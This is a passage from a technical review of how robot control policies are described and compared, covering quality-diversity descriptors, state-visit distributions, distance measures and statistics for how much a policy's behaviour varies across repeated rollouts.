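Experimenters can also run each policy several times before adding it to the archive and use the average result. This makes lucky entries rarer, but it doesn't make the search prefer steadier policies. Flageat, Grillotti and Cully (2023) tested this in *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* using a simulated arm with several joints. The descriptor was the gripper's position, and the archive had 100 by 100 cells.

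In one task, every policy has a return of 0. The simulator adds a small random error to the recorded gripper position if the product of the joint angles is zero or positive, and a much larger one otherwise. Different combinations of joint angles can put the gripper in the same place, so the same cell can hold a steady policy or an erratic one. Choosing the steady policy would not lower the return, since all returns are equal.

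The experimenters tested ordinary MAP-Elites and a version that averages 30 rollouts of each policy. Neither selected the steadier policies across the grid, because a new policy replaces the stored one only if its return is higher. Here no return is ever higher, so the first policy stored in each cell stays there. Averaging improves the estimate of where a policy belongs in the grid, but it discards the spread between rollouts. A third version, which optimised steadiness directly, did select the steadier policies.

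The noise in this task affects only the recorded position, so the simulated arm moves identically each time. The task tests whether a method can select for low variance, but we learn little from it about how real arms vary. A more realistic task in the same benchmark adds the noise to one joint, which changes the arm's motion. The steadiest solutions fold the arm back so that the gripper sits exactly over the noisy joint, where turning that joint doesn't change the gripper's position. Neither ordinary MAP-Elites nor the averaging version found these solutions.

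Averaging can make the archive worse. In another task, the recorded position is usually off by a small amount but occasionally jumps a long way. A few such jumps can pull an average of 30 rollouts into the wrong cell, and the averaging version did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. When the error is always large, using many more rollouts doesn't help much. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the grid's width, an average of 100 rollouts lands in the right cell only about one time in seven, even for a policy whose true position is at the centre of its cell.

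### Who chooses what counts as different?

In MAP-Elites, the user chooses a descriptor to suit the archive's purpose. Cully and colleagues wanted a robot that could walk after damage, and the choice hardly mattered for that. Several other descriptors gave similar results, including sets of six numbers drawn at random from the 63. An archive can therefore be useful for damage recovery even if its descriptor misses differences that a bystander would notice.

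The choice did matter in their experiment with an eight-joint arm. The arm had to drop a ball into a bin, and the descriptor recorded only the gripper's final position. An arm can reach the same point with its elbow bent to either side, which matters a great deal to someone standing on one of those sides, but MAP-Elites keeps only one policy per gripper position. The arm succeeded in every trial with 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of trials with the other two. Cully and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the descriptor, which does not capture every important way the arm's behaviour can vary.

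A descriptor can also exaggerate differences. Hedayatian and colleagues described a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour by its foot contacts, and found policies that stood still with different patterns of foot contact. These policies counted as diverse under the descriptor, and they earned enough reward for staying upright to pass the usual quality threshold, so the researchers had to raise it to exclude them.

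Learned descriptors take part of the choice away from the designer. AURORA, a quality-diversity method, records large amounts of sensor data during each rollout and compresses them into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) credits Cully (2019) with a version that uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. A later version by Grillotti and Cully uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the data into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) explains that AURORA alternates between filling the archive and retraining the compression on the behaviours found so far. After each retraining, it recomputes the descriptors of all stored policies.

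The same rollout can therefore have different descriptors at different stages of the search. Two searches may also learn different compressions, so an experimenter who wants to compare policies from both has to freeze one compression and apply it to all the policies.

The designer still influences the result by choosing which sensor data to record and in what units. Suppose the data contain the robot's position in the room, which varies by metres, and its distance from a person's hand, which varies by two centimetres. If both are in metres, principal component analysis with a single component will keep almost only the position. If the distance is in millimetres and the position in metres, the distance will dominate instead.

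Designers can also steer a learned descriptor by choosing an adaptation task for it to serve. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) describes RUDA, a successor to AURORA that biases the descriptor towards behaviour that helps with the chosen task.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, argue that hand-made descriptors restrict the search to predefined notions of diversity. They instead compute the descriptor from the policy's occupancy and compress it into a few dimensions meant to capture the most significant differences in behaviour. The method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) learns a descriptor and a set of skills directly on physical robots rather than in simulation. The robots can then reuse selected skills after damage.

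Another option is to describe a policy by its actions, using an action embedding. The experimenter gives every policy the same list of states and records the action it outputs in each. This needs no rollouts, and it can reveal how policies differ in states they don't normally visit, such as what the cup robot would do if somebody put it down on the other side of the table. However, small differences in action can have large effects, as they did for Kanervisto and colleagues' two policies at the doorway.

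To measure how diverse a group of policies is, an experimenter can put the similarity of each pair in a table and take the table's determinant. For two policies with similarity k, where 1 means identical, the determinant is 1 − k². In a larger group, the determinant is 0 if any two policies are identical. Hedayatian and colleagues mention a method by Parker-Holder and others (2020) that measures a group's diversity with a determinant.

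Whatever the method, a descriptor can only include what somebody has measured. Cully and colleagues considered 63 numbers, all of which describe the robot's own movement, energy use and contact with the ground. None describes people nearby. For the person at the table, a more useful descriptor might be the shortest distance between them and the robot during each trip. To compute it, the experimenter would also have to record the person's position.

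## What does the distribution of visited states record, and what does it leave out?

The state-marginal distribution of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, averaged over rollouts. Unlike a behaviour descriptor, it doesn't require anyone to pick out the features of interest in advance, beyond choosing which variables make up the state. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, define it for rollouts of T steps as

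ρ(s) = E[ (1/T) Σ_t 1(s_t = s) ]

The distribution of visited states is the undiscounted state-action occupancy, summed over actions and divided by the number of time steps, T. If the reward depends only on the state, two policies with the same distribution of visited states also have the same expected return, because expected return is linear in the occupancy.

### Counting visits

To estimate ρ, an experimenter runs one checkpoint many times, records the state at every step and counts how often each state occurs. On a floor divided into 100 cells, the result is a list of 100 numbers, each giving the share of steps the robot spent in one cell.

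If the rollouts differ in length, the experimenter has to decide how to weight them. Suppose a robot goes left in half of its rollouts and right in the other half, and each left rollout takes 10 steps while each right rollout takes 40. Pooling all recorded states puts 80% of them on the right, whereas averaging the share from each rollout gives 50%. Both figures are valid, but the first weights every time step equally and the second weights every rollout equally, so the experimenter should report which one was used.

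Joint angles and positions are continuous, so a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. The experimenter can divide each variable into intervals and count visits to the resulting cells, or fit a smooth density to the recorded states. Lee and colleagues fit such a density during training and reward the policy for visiting states that it visits less often than a chosen target distribution specifies.

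### Five ways to compare two distributions

When distributions p and q are recorded as the share of visits in each cell, the simplest way to compare them is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no cell. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)), which is infinite if q is zero in a cell where p is not. It also depends on the order of p and q, so experimenters often add the values for both orders. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) lists earlier work that trained policies to match a target distribution using the KL divergence or related measures.

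**A fitted Gaussian.** The experimenter replaces each set of states with a normal distribution that has the same mean and spread. For one variable, the KL divergence is then

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

Fitting a normal distribution to the visited states is fast, but a normal distribution has only one peak. Suppose a cup robot passes 1 metre to the left of the table's centre in half of its rollouts and 1 metre to the right in the other half. Its sideways position has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A robot on an empty floor that spreads its time evenly between 1.73 metres left and right of the centre has the same mean and standard deviation. The KL divergence between the two fits is therefore 0, even though the cup robot is never in the middle and the other robot is.

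A mixture model, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, can have one peak on each side of the table. But the KL divergence between two mixtures has no simple formula, so the experimenter has to approximate it.

A **trained discriminator** is a neural network that learns to guess which of two policies a state came from. With equal numbers of states from each policy, the ideal network outputs D(s) = p(s)/(p(s) + q(s)), where p and q are the policies' state densities, so D/(1 − D) gives the ratio p/q. Its accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a distance of 0.5 gives 75% accuracy. A real network may do worse, so accuracy near 50% can mean either that the policies visit similar states or that the network is badly trained.

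The **Wasserstein distance** between p and q is the smallest average distance we would have to move sand to turn a heap shaped like p into one shaped like q. To compute it, we need a distance between states.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares p and q using a similarity function k, which the experimenter chooses, for pairs of states. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two states drawn from p, plus the average similarity between two states drawn from q, minus twice the average similarity between a state from p and one from q.

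We can compare a robot that parks in one spot for the whole rollout with robots parked elsewhere along the same wall. For the MMD, we use the kernel k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in metres between two positions.

| Distance between the parking spots | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4 m | 1 | infinite | 4 | 1.41 |
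| 8 m | 1 | infinite | 8 | 1.41 |

Total variation and the KL divergence show only that the robots are never in the same place. The MMD distinguishes half a metre from four metres but levels off beyond the range of its similarity function. For someone who needs to walk past, the Wasserstein distance is the most informative of the four.

### Comparing policies as if they were speakers

Kanervisto and colleagues compared several of these methods and one of their own, which they adapted from software that recognises people by their voices. They wanted a description of behaviour that works for any task and any kind of policy.

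They considered comparing policies by their actions but rejected it. One reason is the doorway example, in which a single action separates two otherwise similar policies. Another is that as the environment becomes more random, two policies drift about in the same way whatever actions they choose, but a comparison of their actions still rates them as very different. Comparing actions also counts disagreements in places that neither policy can reach. In a small world with a sealed-off region, this produced a large distance between two policies that behaved identically everywhere they could go. Counting those disagreements is a fault only if the robot will never be placed in the sealed-off region.

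Their own method works as follows:

1. Run each policy for a number of rollouts and store every state.
2. Pool the states of all policies and fit one shared mixture of K Gaussians.
3. For each policy, calculate n_k, the number of its states that belong to component k, and E_k, the average of those states. States between components count fractionally.
4. Move the mean of each component towards the policy's own average. The new mean is α_k E_k + (1 − α_k) μ_k, where μ_k is the shared mean and α_k = n_k/(n_k + 16).
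5. Join the new means into one long list, the policy supervector.

The distance between two policies is half the weighted sum of the squared differences between their component means, with each difference measured relative to the spread of that component. This distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures.

The method adapts the means but not the weights, so it can miss differences in how often policies visit each region. Suppose we compare only two policies, one that always passes the table on the left and one that always passes it on the right, and the shared mixture has separate components for each side. The left-hand mean already equals the average of the left-going policy's states, so step 4 doesn't move it. The right-going policy has no states there, so its left-hand mean doesn't move either. The same happens on the right, so the distance is zero.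 Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one could also adapt the weights, which would reveal the difference. The problem is probably milder in their experiments, where many policies visited overlapping regions.

They tested the methods on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum (3 state variables), balancing a pole on a cart (4), swinging up a two-link arm (6), landing a spacecraft (8) and walking on two legs (24). For each task, they trained three policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and saved 100 checkpoints per training run. They recorded 200 rollouts of every checkpoint, then calculated distances from random subsets of 10 to 100 rollouts to see how much the results depended on the sample.

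| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per policy | distances follow differences in return, but need many rollouts to settle |
| Discriminator | the same |
| Supervector with 64 components | steadier, even with few rollouts |
| Ten intervals per state variable | accurate and steady, but ran out of memory on the two-legged walker |
| Neural encoder of whole trajectories | performed poorly and was the slowest to train |

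The number of components mattered, and on some tasks one to four gave the steadiest distances. To check whether a method separated policies that behave differently, they measured how well its distances matched differences in average return. This is a sensible first test, since policies with different returns must behave differently, but it doesn't test whether a method can separate policies with the same return, which is what we need here. Their evidence on this comes from the small artificial worlds.

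They then used supervectors to follow about 30,000 policies through training. Evolutionary methods covered a wide range of behaviours, while each reinforcement-learning run stayed within a narrow range. On most tasks, PPO policies' behaviour changed less between successive checkpoints as their returns improved. In a separate test, they limited how far each training update could change the policy. A limit based on actions worked better than limits based on visited states, so their argument against using actions applies to describing finished policies, not to training them.

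### A patrol robot with two rooms

Because ρ is an average over rollouts, it does not show how much individual rollouts differ. Suppose a patrol robot starts at the door between two rooms, and its first step takes it into either room with equal probability. Under policy A, it stays in that room for the rest of the rollout. Under policy B, it changes rooms with probability 0.1 at each later step. Both policies spend half of their time in each room on average, so their state marginals are equal and any distance between those marginals is zero.

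The single rollouts look nothing alike. Under A, the share of time in the left room is always 0 or 1. Under B, a stay lasts ten steps on average, and the shares even out as the rollout gets longer. The standard deviation of the share between rollouts is:

| Steps after the first | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Under A, a person who works in the left room has the robot there all day or not at all, and can't know which until the robot has chosen a room. Under B, the robot comes and goes during the day. Flageat and colleagues define a policy's reproducibility by how widely its returns spread between rollouts. Under A, the time the robot spends in each room has the same kind of spread.

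It also affects how many rollouts an experimenter needs. Estimating the average share with a standard error of 0.05 takes nine 100-step rollouts of B but 100 rollouts of A. Making A's rollouts longer doesn't help, because each one contains only one choice of room.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study goals that depend nonlinearly on the state distribution. An experimenter can average the distribution over infinitely many rollouts and score the result, or score the distribution from each finite set of rollouts and average the scores. The two methods always agree for the return, because it is linear in the state distribution, but they can differ for nonlinear goals.

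We can reuse the score that favoured a fixed side of the table, p² + (1 − p)², with p now the share of time in the left room. Policy A's averaged distribution scores 0.5, but every single rollout scores 1. If we pool n of A's rollouts before scoring, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.5/n. Policy B's averaged distribution also scores 0.5, and a single rollout of 100 steps scores about 0.54. Whether A counts as consistent therefore depends on whether we score its rollouts separately or together, because it stays in one room during a rollout but can change rooms between rollouts.

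Mutti and colleagues prove that when a robot will be judged on n rollouts, the loss from optimising the averaged version is at most proportional to 1/√n. They acknowledge that the loss in a given task may be small, but point out that a robot trained in simulation is often judged on a single real rollout, for which the bound is largest. In one of their simulated examples, the policy had to spend a third of its 12 steps in one state and two thirds in another. The policy that was optimal on average missed this split in some rollouts, while a policy that could remember its earlier steps achieved it every time.

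They also suggested that the difference fades when rollouts go on forever. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that this depends on whether the robot can settle in separate regions that it never leaves. Policy A can, which is why its column in the table stays at 0.50. Policy B keeps returning to both rooms, so one long enough rollout reveals its whole distribution. When Santos and colleagues added a small chance of jumping from any state to any other, the difference disappeared in endless rollouts without discounting. But a real shift ends, and if somebody pushes the robot into the other room once in 10,000 steps, almost every 100-step rollout of A will still take place in one room.

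### What a memory adds

Policy C changes rooms after every tenth step, so it spends exactly half of each 100-step rollout in each room. Its state marginal is the same as those of A and B, and the share of time it spends in each room doesn't vary between rollouts. But C needs a clock or a memory, because the current room alone doesn't determine when the robot should leave.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) state in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that, for any policy that uses its history, some policy that depends only on the current state and the time has exactly the same state marginal. The second policy randomises where the first would use its history. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. An agent with memory visits one and then the other, but an agent without memory has to choose at random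 each time it is in the middle. If both choices are even and independent, half of the rollouts visit one room twice and never enter the other, even though the average coverage across rollouts is uniform.

Training methods that aim for a target distribution may use this freedom. The method of Lee and colleagues returns a collection of policies from different stages of training and picks one at random for each rollout. The collection as a whole matches the target, even if individual rollouts do not. This is acceptable for exploring an environment, which was their purpose, but undesirable in a robot that works around people.

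Keeping one distribution per rollout, instead of averaging them, solves this problem. In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) treat the share of time a single rollout spends in each state as random and study how these shares are distributed. In their T-shaped maze, a policy walks to the fork and then turns back (probability 1/6), goes right (1/2) or goes left (1/3). Their method keeps a separate distribution for each outcome, along with its probability, whereas the usual occupancy blends all three into one distribution.

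Comparing two policies in this form requires a distance between collections of distributions. In their proofs, Wiltzer and colleagues use a two-level Wasserstein distance, which compares the collections using the Wasserstein distances between their individual distributions. If the two rooms are one unit apart, policies A and B are about 0.38 apart by this measure over 100 steps, while the distance between their state marginals is 0.

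### Order and timing

Averaging over time removes the order of events. A robot that circles the table clockwise spends the same share of time in each cell as one that circles it anticlockwise. Halving the robot's speed also leaves these shares unchanged, because the definition divides by the length of the rollout. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes a related loss in summaries of expected future visits, which can't be used to simulate the path through the states.

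Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, examined several earlier methods that train a robot from a video by matching its camera frames to the demonstration's with the Wasserstein distance, regardless of when each frame occurs. They constructed a case in which a robot that passes through the required stages in reverse order earns the same reward as one that follows the demonstration. They then trained simulated arms on ten tasks from videos whose speed they had altered. Policies trained with plain Wasserstein matching averaged 4% of the expert's return, while those rewarded for covering the stages in the right order averaged 50%.

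Comparing whole trajectories step by step preserves order, but it is sensitive to phase. Suppose two robots walk with the same gait, half a cycle apart, and each hip swings 20 degrees either way as a sine wave. The root-mean-square difference between their hip angles is 28 degrees. A robot that stands still with its hip at 0 differs from either of them by only 14 degrees, so by this measure it is closer to the walking gait than the same gait started half a cycle later. The two walkers have identical state marginals over whole cycles.

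Dynamic time warping reduces this problem by stretching and compressing time. It matches the first frames of the two trajectories, matches their last frames, and keeps all the matches in order, but it can match several frames of one trajectory to a single frame of the other. This discards too much information about timing. If a robot makes its usual trip but freezes for half a minute in front of somebody, all the frozen frames can match one frame of the normal trip, and the distance is zero. The state marginal would record the stop as extra time in that place. Huey and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a robot that stalls at the second stage earns the same time-warping reward as one that completes the task.

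Whether phase should count depends on the task. Few people would care which foot a walking robot starts on. But when an arm sweeps across a shared workbench, a half-cycle difference in phase can put the arm in a space that would otherwise be free at that moment.

### Which variables, and in which units?

A state marginal can show differences only in the variables it records. If the experimenter records the robot's heading as well as its position, the distribution separates the clockwise and anticlockwise robots. Adding the time since the start recovers some of the timing, because the distribution then records where the robot tends to be at each moment. It still doesn't show that a robot under policy A stays where it is, since under both A and B the robot is in each room with probability one half at every moment. Recording the whole history as part of the state would recover everything, but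 two rooms and 100 steps allow about 10³⁰ histories.

The recorded variables can differ from the ones the policy uses. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest, for example, storing only a robot's coordinates in a maze, or compressing camera images into a few numbers before recording them. Making these choices requires some of the designer's judgement that using the state marginal seemed to avoid.

Changing an angle from radians to degrees leaves the KL divergence between fitted Gaussians unchanged, because the divergence measures differences relative to the spread. The Wasserstein distance and the MMD depend on the units, so the variable with the largest numbers dominates them, as it does in principal component analysis.

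Distances can also depend on which other policies are compared. Kanervisto and colleagues divide each variable into ten intervals between its smallest and largest values in the whole data set. If one policy throws the robot 20 metres while the rest stay within 2, the others all fall into one or two intervals and look alike. Distances between supervectors also depend on the other policies, because the common mixture comes from the pooled states.

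The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, the pendulum has 1,000 cells and the two-legged walker has 10²⁴. Storing only the visited cells would save memory, but there would still be too little data to fill the grid. Suppose a policy visits 1,000 cells equally often, and we draw two samples of 10,000 independent states from it. The expected total variation between the samples is about 0.18. With 10²⁴ cells, two such samples might not share a single cell, and their total variation would then be 1, the maximum. A simple safeguard is to split each checkpoint's rollouts in two and measure the distance between the halves. Differences between policies mean little unless they are clearly larger than the distance between halves.

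A fitted Gaussian needs far fewer numbers, 324 for 24 variables, but it always has a single peak, even if the data have several. Kanervisto and colleagues list two limits that apply to all the methods they compared: every policy has to run in the environment to produce data, and the environment has to be the same for all of them. They expect the second condition to be hard to meet with real robots.

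### What each description can distinguish

The table compares four descriptions on pairs of behaviours. The descriptor is the share of time the robot spends on the left, recorded separately for each rollout. The state marginal and the state-action occupancy are averages over rollouts. The state contains only the robot's position or room, except for the gaits, where it contains the joint angles and speeds.

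| Pair of behaviours | Descriptor, per rollout | State marginal | State-action occupancy | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left or always right of the table | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clockwise or anticlockwise round the table | no | no | yes | yes |
| Patrol A (stays) or B (changes at random) | yes, by its spread | no | yes | yes |
| Patrol B or C (changes every tenth step) | yes, by its spread | no | no | yes |
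| The same gait, half a cycle apart | no | no | no | yes, perhaps unhelpfully |
| Different reactions in places the robot never visits | no | no | no | no |

The state-action occupancy separates A from B because B changes rooms and A never does. It can't separate B from C, because both change rooms in a tenth of their steps. A single number per rollout, the share, can separate them, because it is exactly 0.5 every time for C but varies for B. For questions about repeatability, a crude description of each rollout can therefore be more useful than a detailed description of the average over rollouts.

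## How is variation between rollouts of one policy turned into a number?

Running one checkpoint a hundred times yields a hundred returns and a hundred trajectories. To reduce their variation to one number, an experimenter has to choose what to compare and how to summarise the differences. Flageat and colleagues proposed measures for returns and for behaviour, and tested them on policies from four training methods. These measures are a useful start, but some can be zero for a policy whose behaviour clearly varies between rollouts.

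### The burnt eggs

Flageat and colleagues begin with two policies for a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A cooks an excellent breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Policy B cooks a slightly less good breakfast every morning. Both have the same expected return, though most people would probably prefer B.

They define a policy's reproducibility as the spread of its returns over many rollouts. Their main measure of spread is the median absolute deviation:

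MAD = median(|R_i − median(R)|)

Here R_i is the return of rollout i. Half of the rollouts have returns within one MAD of the median. Flageat and colleagues twice write "mean absolute deviation", which is a different statistic, but their formula uses medians. They also use the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the interval containing the middle half of the returns. In a symmetric distribution, the IQR is twice the MAD. In a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 1.4826 times the MAD, as *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation* (2019) explains.

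To weigh spread against performance, they use the lower confidence bound (LCB), which they take from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive:

LCB = P − α · σ

P is the performance, usually the average return, and σ is the spread, usually the MAD. The user chooses α, which must be at least 0. If α is 0, the LCB is the expected return, and higher values of α favour steadier policies. Training doesn't involve α, so the user can choose it after seeing the results.

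Experimenters often run few rollouts, so a single outlier can change the standard deviation a lot. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because outliers hardly affect it.

### Four training methods on two simulated robots

The experimenters trained policies for two robots in the Brax simulator: Ant, which has four legs, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Each rollout lasted 1,000 steps. They used SAC and TD3, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms that learn to estimate future reward and use the estimates to adjust the policy. SAC trains a stochastic policy, but the experimenters switched off its random sampling during testing. They also used evolution strategies (ES), which try many small random changes to the policy's parameters and move the parameters in the direction that raises the return. A variant called R-ES runs each candidate 32 times and gives equal weight to a high average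 return and a low standard deviation.

In the basic setting, starting states and transitions were random. The other four settings added noise to the actions, observations, parameters or rewards, with the same noise in training and testing. The experimenters trained ten policies per method and setting, and ran each one 256 times. They summarised the ten policies by the interquartile mean, which, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, leaves out the top and bottom quarters before averaging. The steadiest and most erratic policies therefore hardly affect these return MADs:

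| Robot | Noise | ES | R-ES | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Actions | 0.87 | 0.55 | 119.22 | 107.94 |
| Ant | Starting state only | 0.31 | 0.11 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| Ant | Observations | 0.72 | 0.15 | 56.34 | 143.77 |
| Ant | Parameters | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 1.20 |
| Ant | Rewards | 0.34 | 0.10 | 78.34 | 79.89 |
| HalfCheetah | Actions | 182.33 | 134.01 | 209.95 | 139.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Starting state only | 154.06 | 100.33 | 150.87 | 100.32 |
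| HalfCheetah | Observations | 192.72 | 126.61 | 279.67 | 229.85 |
| HalfCheetah | Parameters | 200.30 | 134.96 | 125.78 | 174.45 |
| HalfCheetah | Rewards | 184.30 | 129.36 | 206.92 | 141.14 |

The results for Ant, but not HalfCheetah, support Flageat and colleagues' conclusion that methods based on evolution strategies give more reproducible policies under every kind of noise. On HalfCheetah, ES had a higher MAD than TD3 in four of the five settings and than SAC in two. R-ES always had a lower MAD than ES, so training directly for steadiness seemed to help.

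On Ant, the steadier policies usually had lower returns. Under action noise, SAC had an average return of 6,752 and ES 4,349. On HalfCheetah, ES had a lower average return than TD3 (2,213 against 3,462) and was no steadier.

A low MAD can also come from a policy that does almost nothing. With noise in the parameters, R-ES on Ant had a MAD of 0.00 and an average return of 6, compared with at least 4,600 in the other settings, so the robot was probably barely moving. Measures of smoothness have the same problem, because an arm that hardly moves looks very smooth. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) therefore separately counts the failed rollouts in which the arm's commands hardly change.

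Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern for SAC and TD3 with different measures. They trained five reinforcement-learning algorithms 30 times each on simulated control tasks and ran every final policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but ranked relatively poorly on the spread and worst cases of the final policies' returns. Chan and colleagues divided these measures by the median performance to compare algorithms with different returns. But the zero point of a return is arbitrary. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the return of every 1,000-step rollout by 1,000 and makes the relative spread smaller, even though the robot moves as before.

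### What the MAD can miss

Flageat and colleagues don't score the breakfasts, so we assign 100 to a perfect breakfast, 0 to a burnt one, and 85 to every breakfast policy B makes.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 85 | 85 |
| Median return | 100 | 85 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 35.7 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 | 85 |

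More than half of policy A's breakfasts score exactly 100, so its MAD is zero. Its IQR is also zero, and would stay zero unless the robot burnt the eggs on at least a quarter of mornings. If P is the average return and the MAD measures spread, the LCB is 85 for both policies whatever the value of α. Flageat and colleagues recommend using the median return for P when there are few rollouts. The LCB is then 100 for A and 85 for B, so A ranks higher whatever the value of α, even though it sometimes burns the eggs. With the average and the standard deviation, an α of 1 gives an LCB of 49.3 for A and 85 for B.

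Ignoring outliers makes sense when they are measurement errors, but not when they are mornings with burnt eggs, which the user wants to know about. The MAD also suits symmetric distributions better than lopsided ones. *Scale estimation and data-driven tuning constant selection for M-quantile regression* (2020) cites a 1993 argument by Rousseeuw and Croux that the MAD can be inefficient and impractical for highly skewed data. Chan and colleagues prefer the IQR for this reason, and measure risk separately with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of rollouts. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also uses CVaR on repeated rollouts of fixed policies.

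The choice of measure affects the experimental results too. Flageat and colleagues also report LCBs based on the IQR and the standard deviation. By comparing these with the average returns, we can work backwards to rough values for both measures. For Ant with action noise, the results are:

| Measure | SAC | ES | SAC divided by ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 119.22 | 0.87 | 137 |
| Interquartile range | about 324 | about 106 | 3 |
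| Standard deviation | about 1,614 | about 181 | 9 |

ES varies less than SAC on all three measures, but SAC's spread is 137 times as large as ES's on one measure and only three times as large on another. A user should switch from SAC to ES when α exceeds about 20 for the MAD, 11 for the IQR or 1.7 for the standard deviation. Flageat and colleagues used the MAD with an α of 2,000, about a hundred times the value needed to reverse the ranking. This lowered SAC's score to −231,613 and left ES's at 2,578.

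SAC's returns also look like the breakfast robot's. SAC's median return was 7,360, about 600 above its average, and its standard deviation was nine times that of a normal distribution with the same MAD. If one rollout in eight lost about 4,900 points, perhaps because the robot fell over, the gap and standard deviation would be roughly this large. We can't tell whether this happened, because the figures summarise ten policies and don't list the individual returns.

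The MAD for ES on Ant is also puzzling because the IQR is about 120 times as large. On HalfCheetah with the same noise, the IQR is between 1.9 and 2.9 times the MAD for all four methods. For a single policy, a ratio of 120 would mean that at least half of the returns were almost identical while at least a quarter were far away on one side, which would be odd for a robot with noisy motors. Someone should recompute the Ant figures from the individual returns before relying on their exact size.

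### From returns to behaviour

A return is one number, but a description of behaviour is usually a list of numbers, and a larger value isn't better or worse. Flageat and colleagues therefore measure the distance between every two rollouts and take the MAD of those distances. If D is the set of distances, the behavioural MAD is

MAD_B = median(|D − median(D)|)

They first applied it to the foot-contact descriptor, which has four numbers for Ant and two for HalfCheetah. The distance between two rollouts is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. On Ant, the methods ranked much as they did by return. R-ES did consistently well, although its training rewarded steady returns rather than steady behaviour. On HalfCheetah, SAC, TD3 and R-ES kept similar positions, while ES looked much less reproducible than on Ant.

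Flageat and colleagues then used a second representation, which they call the state marginal. Both evolution-based methods looked less reproducible by this representation than by return or foot contact. They suggest that behaviour is more sensitive to noise than returns are. The ranking of training methods therefore depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour, even for the same rollouts.

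A more basic problem is that the formula for behavioural MAD measures how unequal the distances are, when we want to know how large they are. Suppose the robot that carries a cup round a table goes left in five rollouts and right in five, and we count two rollouts as 0 apart if they used the same side and 1 apart if they didn't. (This calculation and those below are again our own.) Of the 45 distinct pairs, 20 have a distance of 0 and 25 have a distance of 1, so the median distance is 1. More than half of the distances equal the median, so the behavioural MAD is 0, the same as for a robot that always goes left. The mean distance is 0.56.

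Flageat and colleagues calculate the MAD over the full matrix of distances, which counts each pair twice and compares each rollout with itself. For the same ten rollouts, the matrix has 50 zeros and 50 ones. The median is 0.5 and every entry is 0.5 away from it, so the behavioural MAD is 0.5. But this depends on an exact tie between zeros and ones. If 256 rollouts split into 128 left and 128 right, the MAD is also 0.5, but it drops to 0 if the split is 129 left and 127 right.

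The measure can also miss variation when the descriptions are long. For example, recording a robot's 24 state variables over 1,000 steps gives 24,000 numbers per rollout. If each number varies independently between rollouts with a standard deviation of 1, almost all pairs of rollouts are about 219 apart, so the behavioural MAD is only about 0.67, or 0.3% of the typical distance.

### A list of states is not a distribution

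Flageat and colleagues use "state marginal" to mean a list of all the states in a rollout, in order. They join the states into one vector and take the L2 distance between the vectors of different rollouts. A state-marginal distribution would instead record how often the robot visited each state, regardless of order.

The difference matters most for walking robots, because starting the same gait half a cycle later changes the list of states a lot but leaves the distribution over whole cycles unchanged. Some of the variation in these scores for the evolution-based methods could therefore be a difference in timing. Flageat and colleagues point out that the large number of dimensions makes the distances less representative, and that other work usually reduces the state to a few variables first. An experimenter could instead measure the distances between the state distributions of single rollouts.

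The score can also include variation caused by the starting state. Flageat and colleagues introduce behavioural reproducibility with the example of a kitchen robot that takes different paths in exactly the same setting, but the starting state was random in all their experiments. The 256 rollouts of a policy therefore differ in where they started as well as in what the robot did from there. A policy that responds sensibly to its starting state can get the same score as one whose behaviour varies at random.

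### Same start, many repeats

A test of the kitchen example has to hold the start fixed. We think the following procedure is sounder:

1. Choose several starting states that cover what the robot will meet in use, and record them, including the positions of objects and people.
2. Run the same checkpoint many times from each start.
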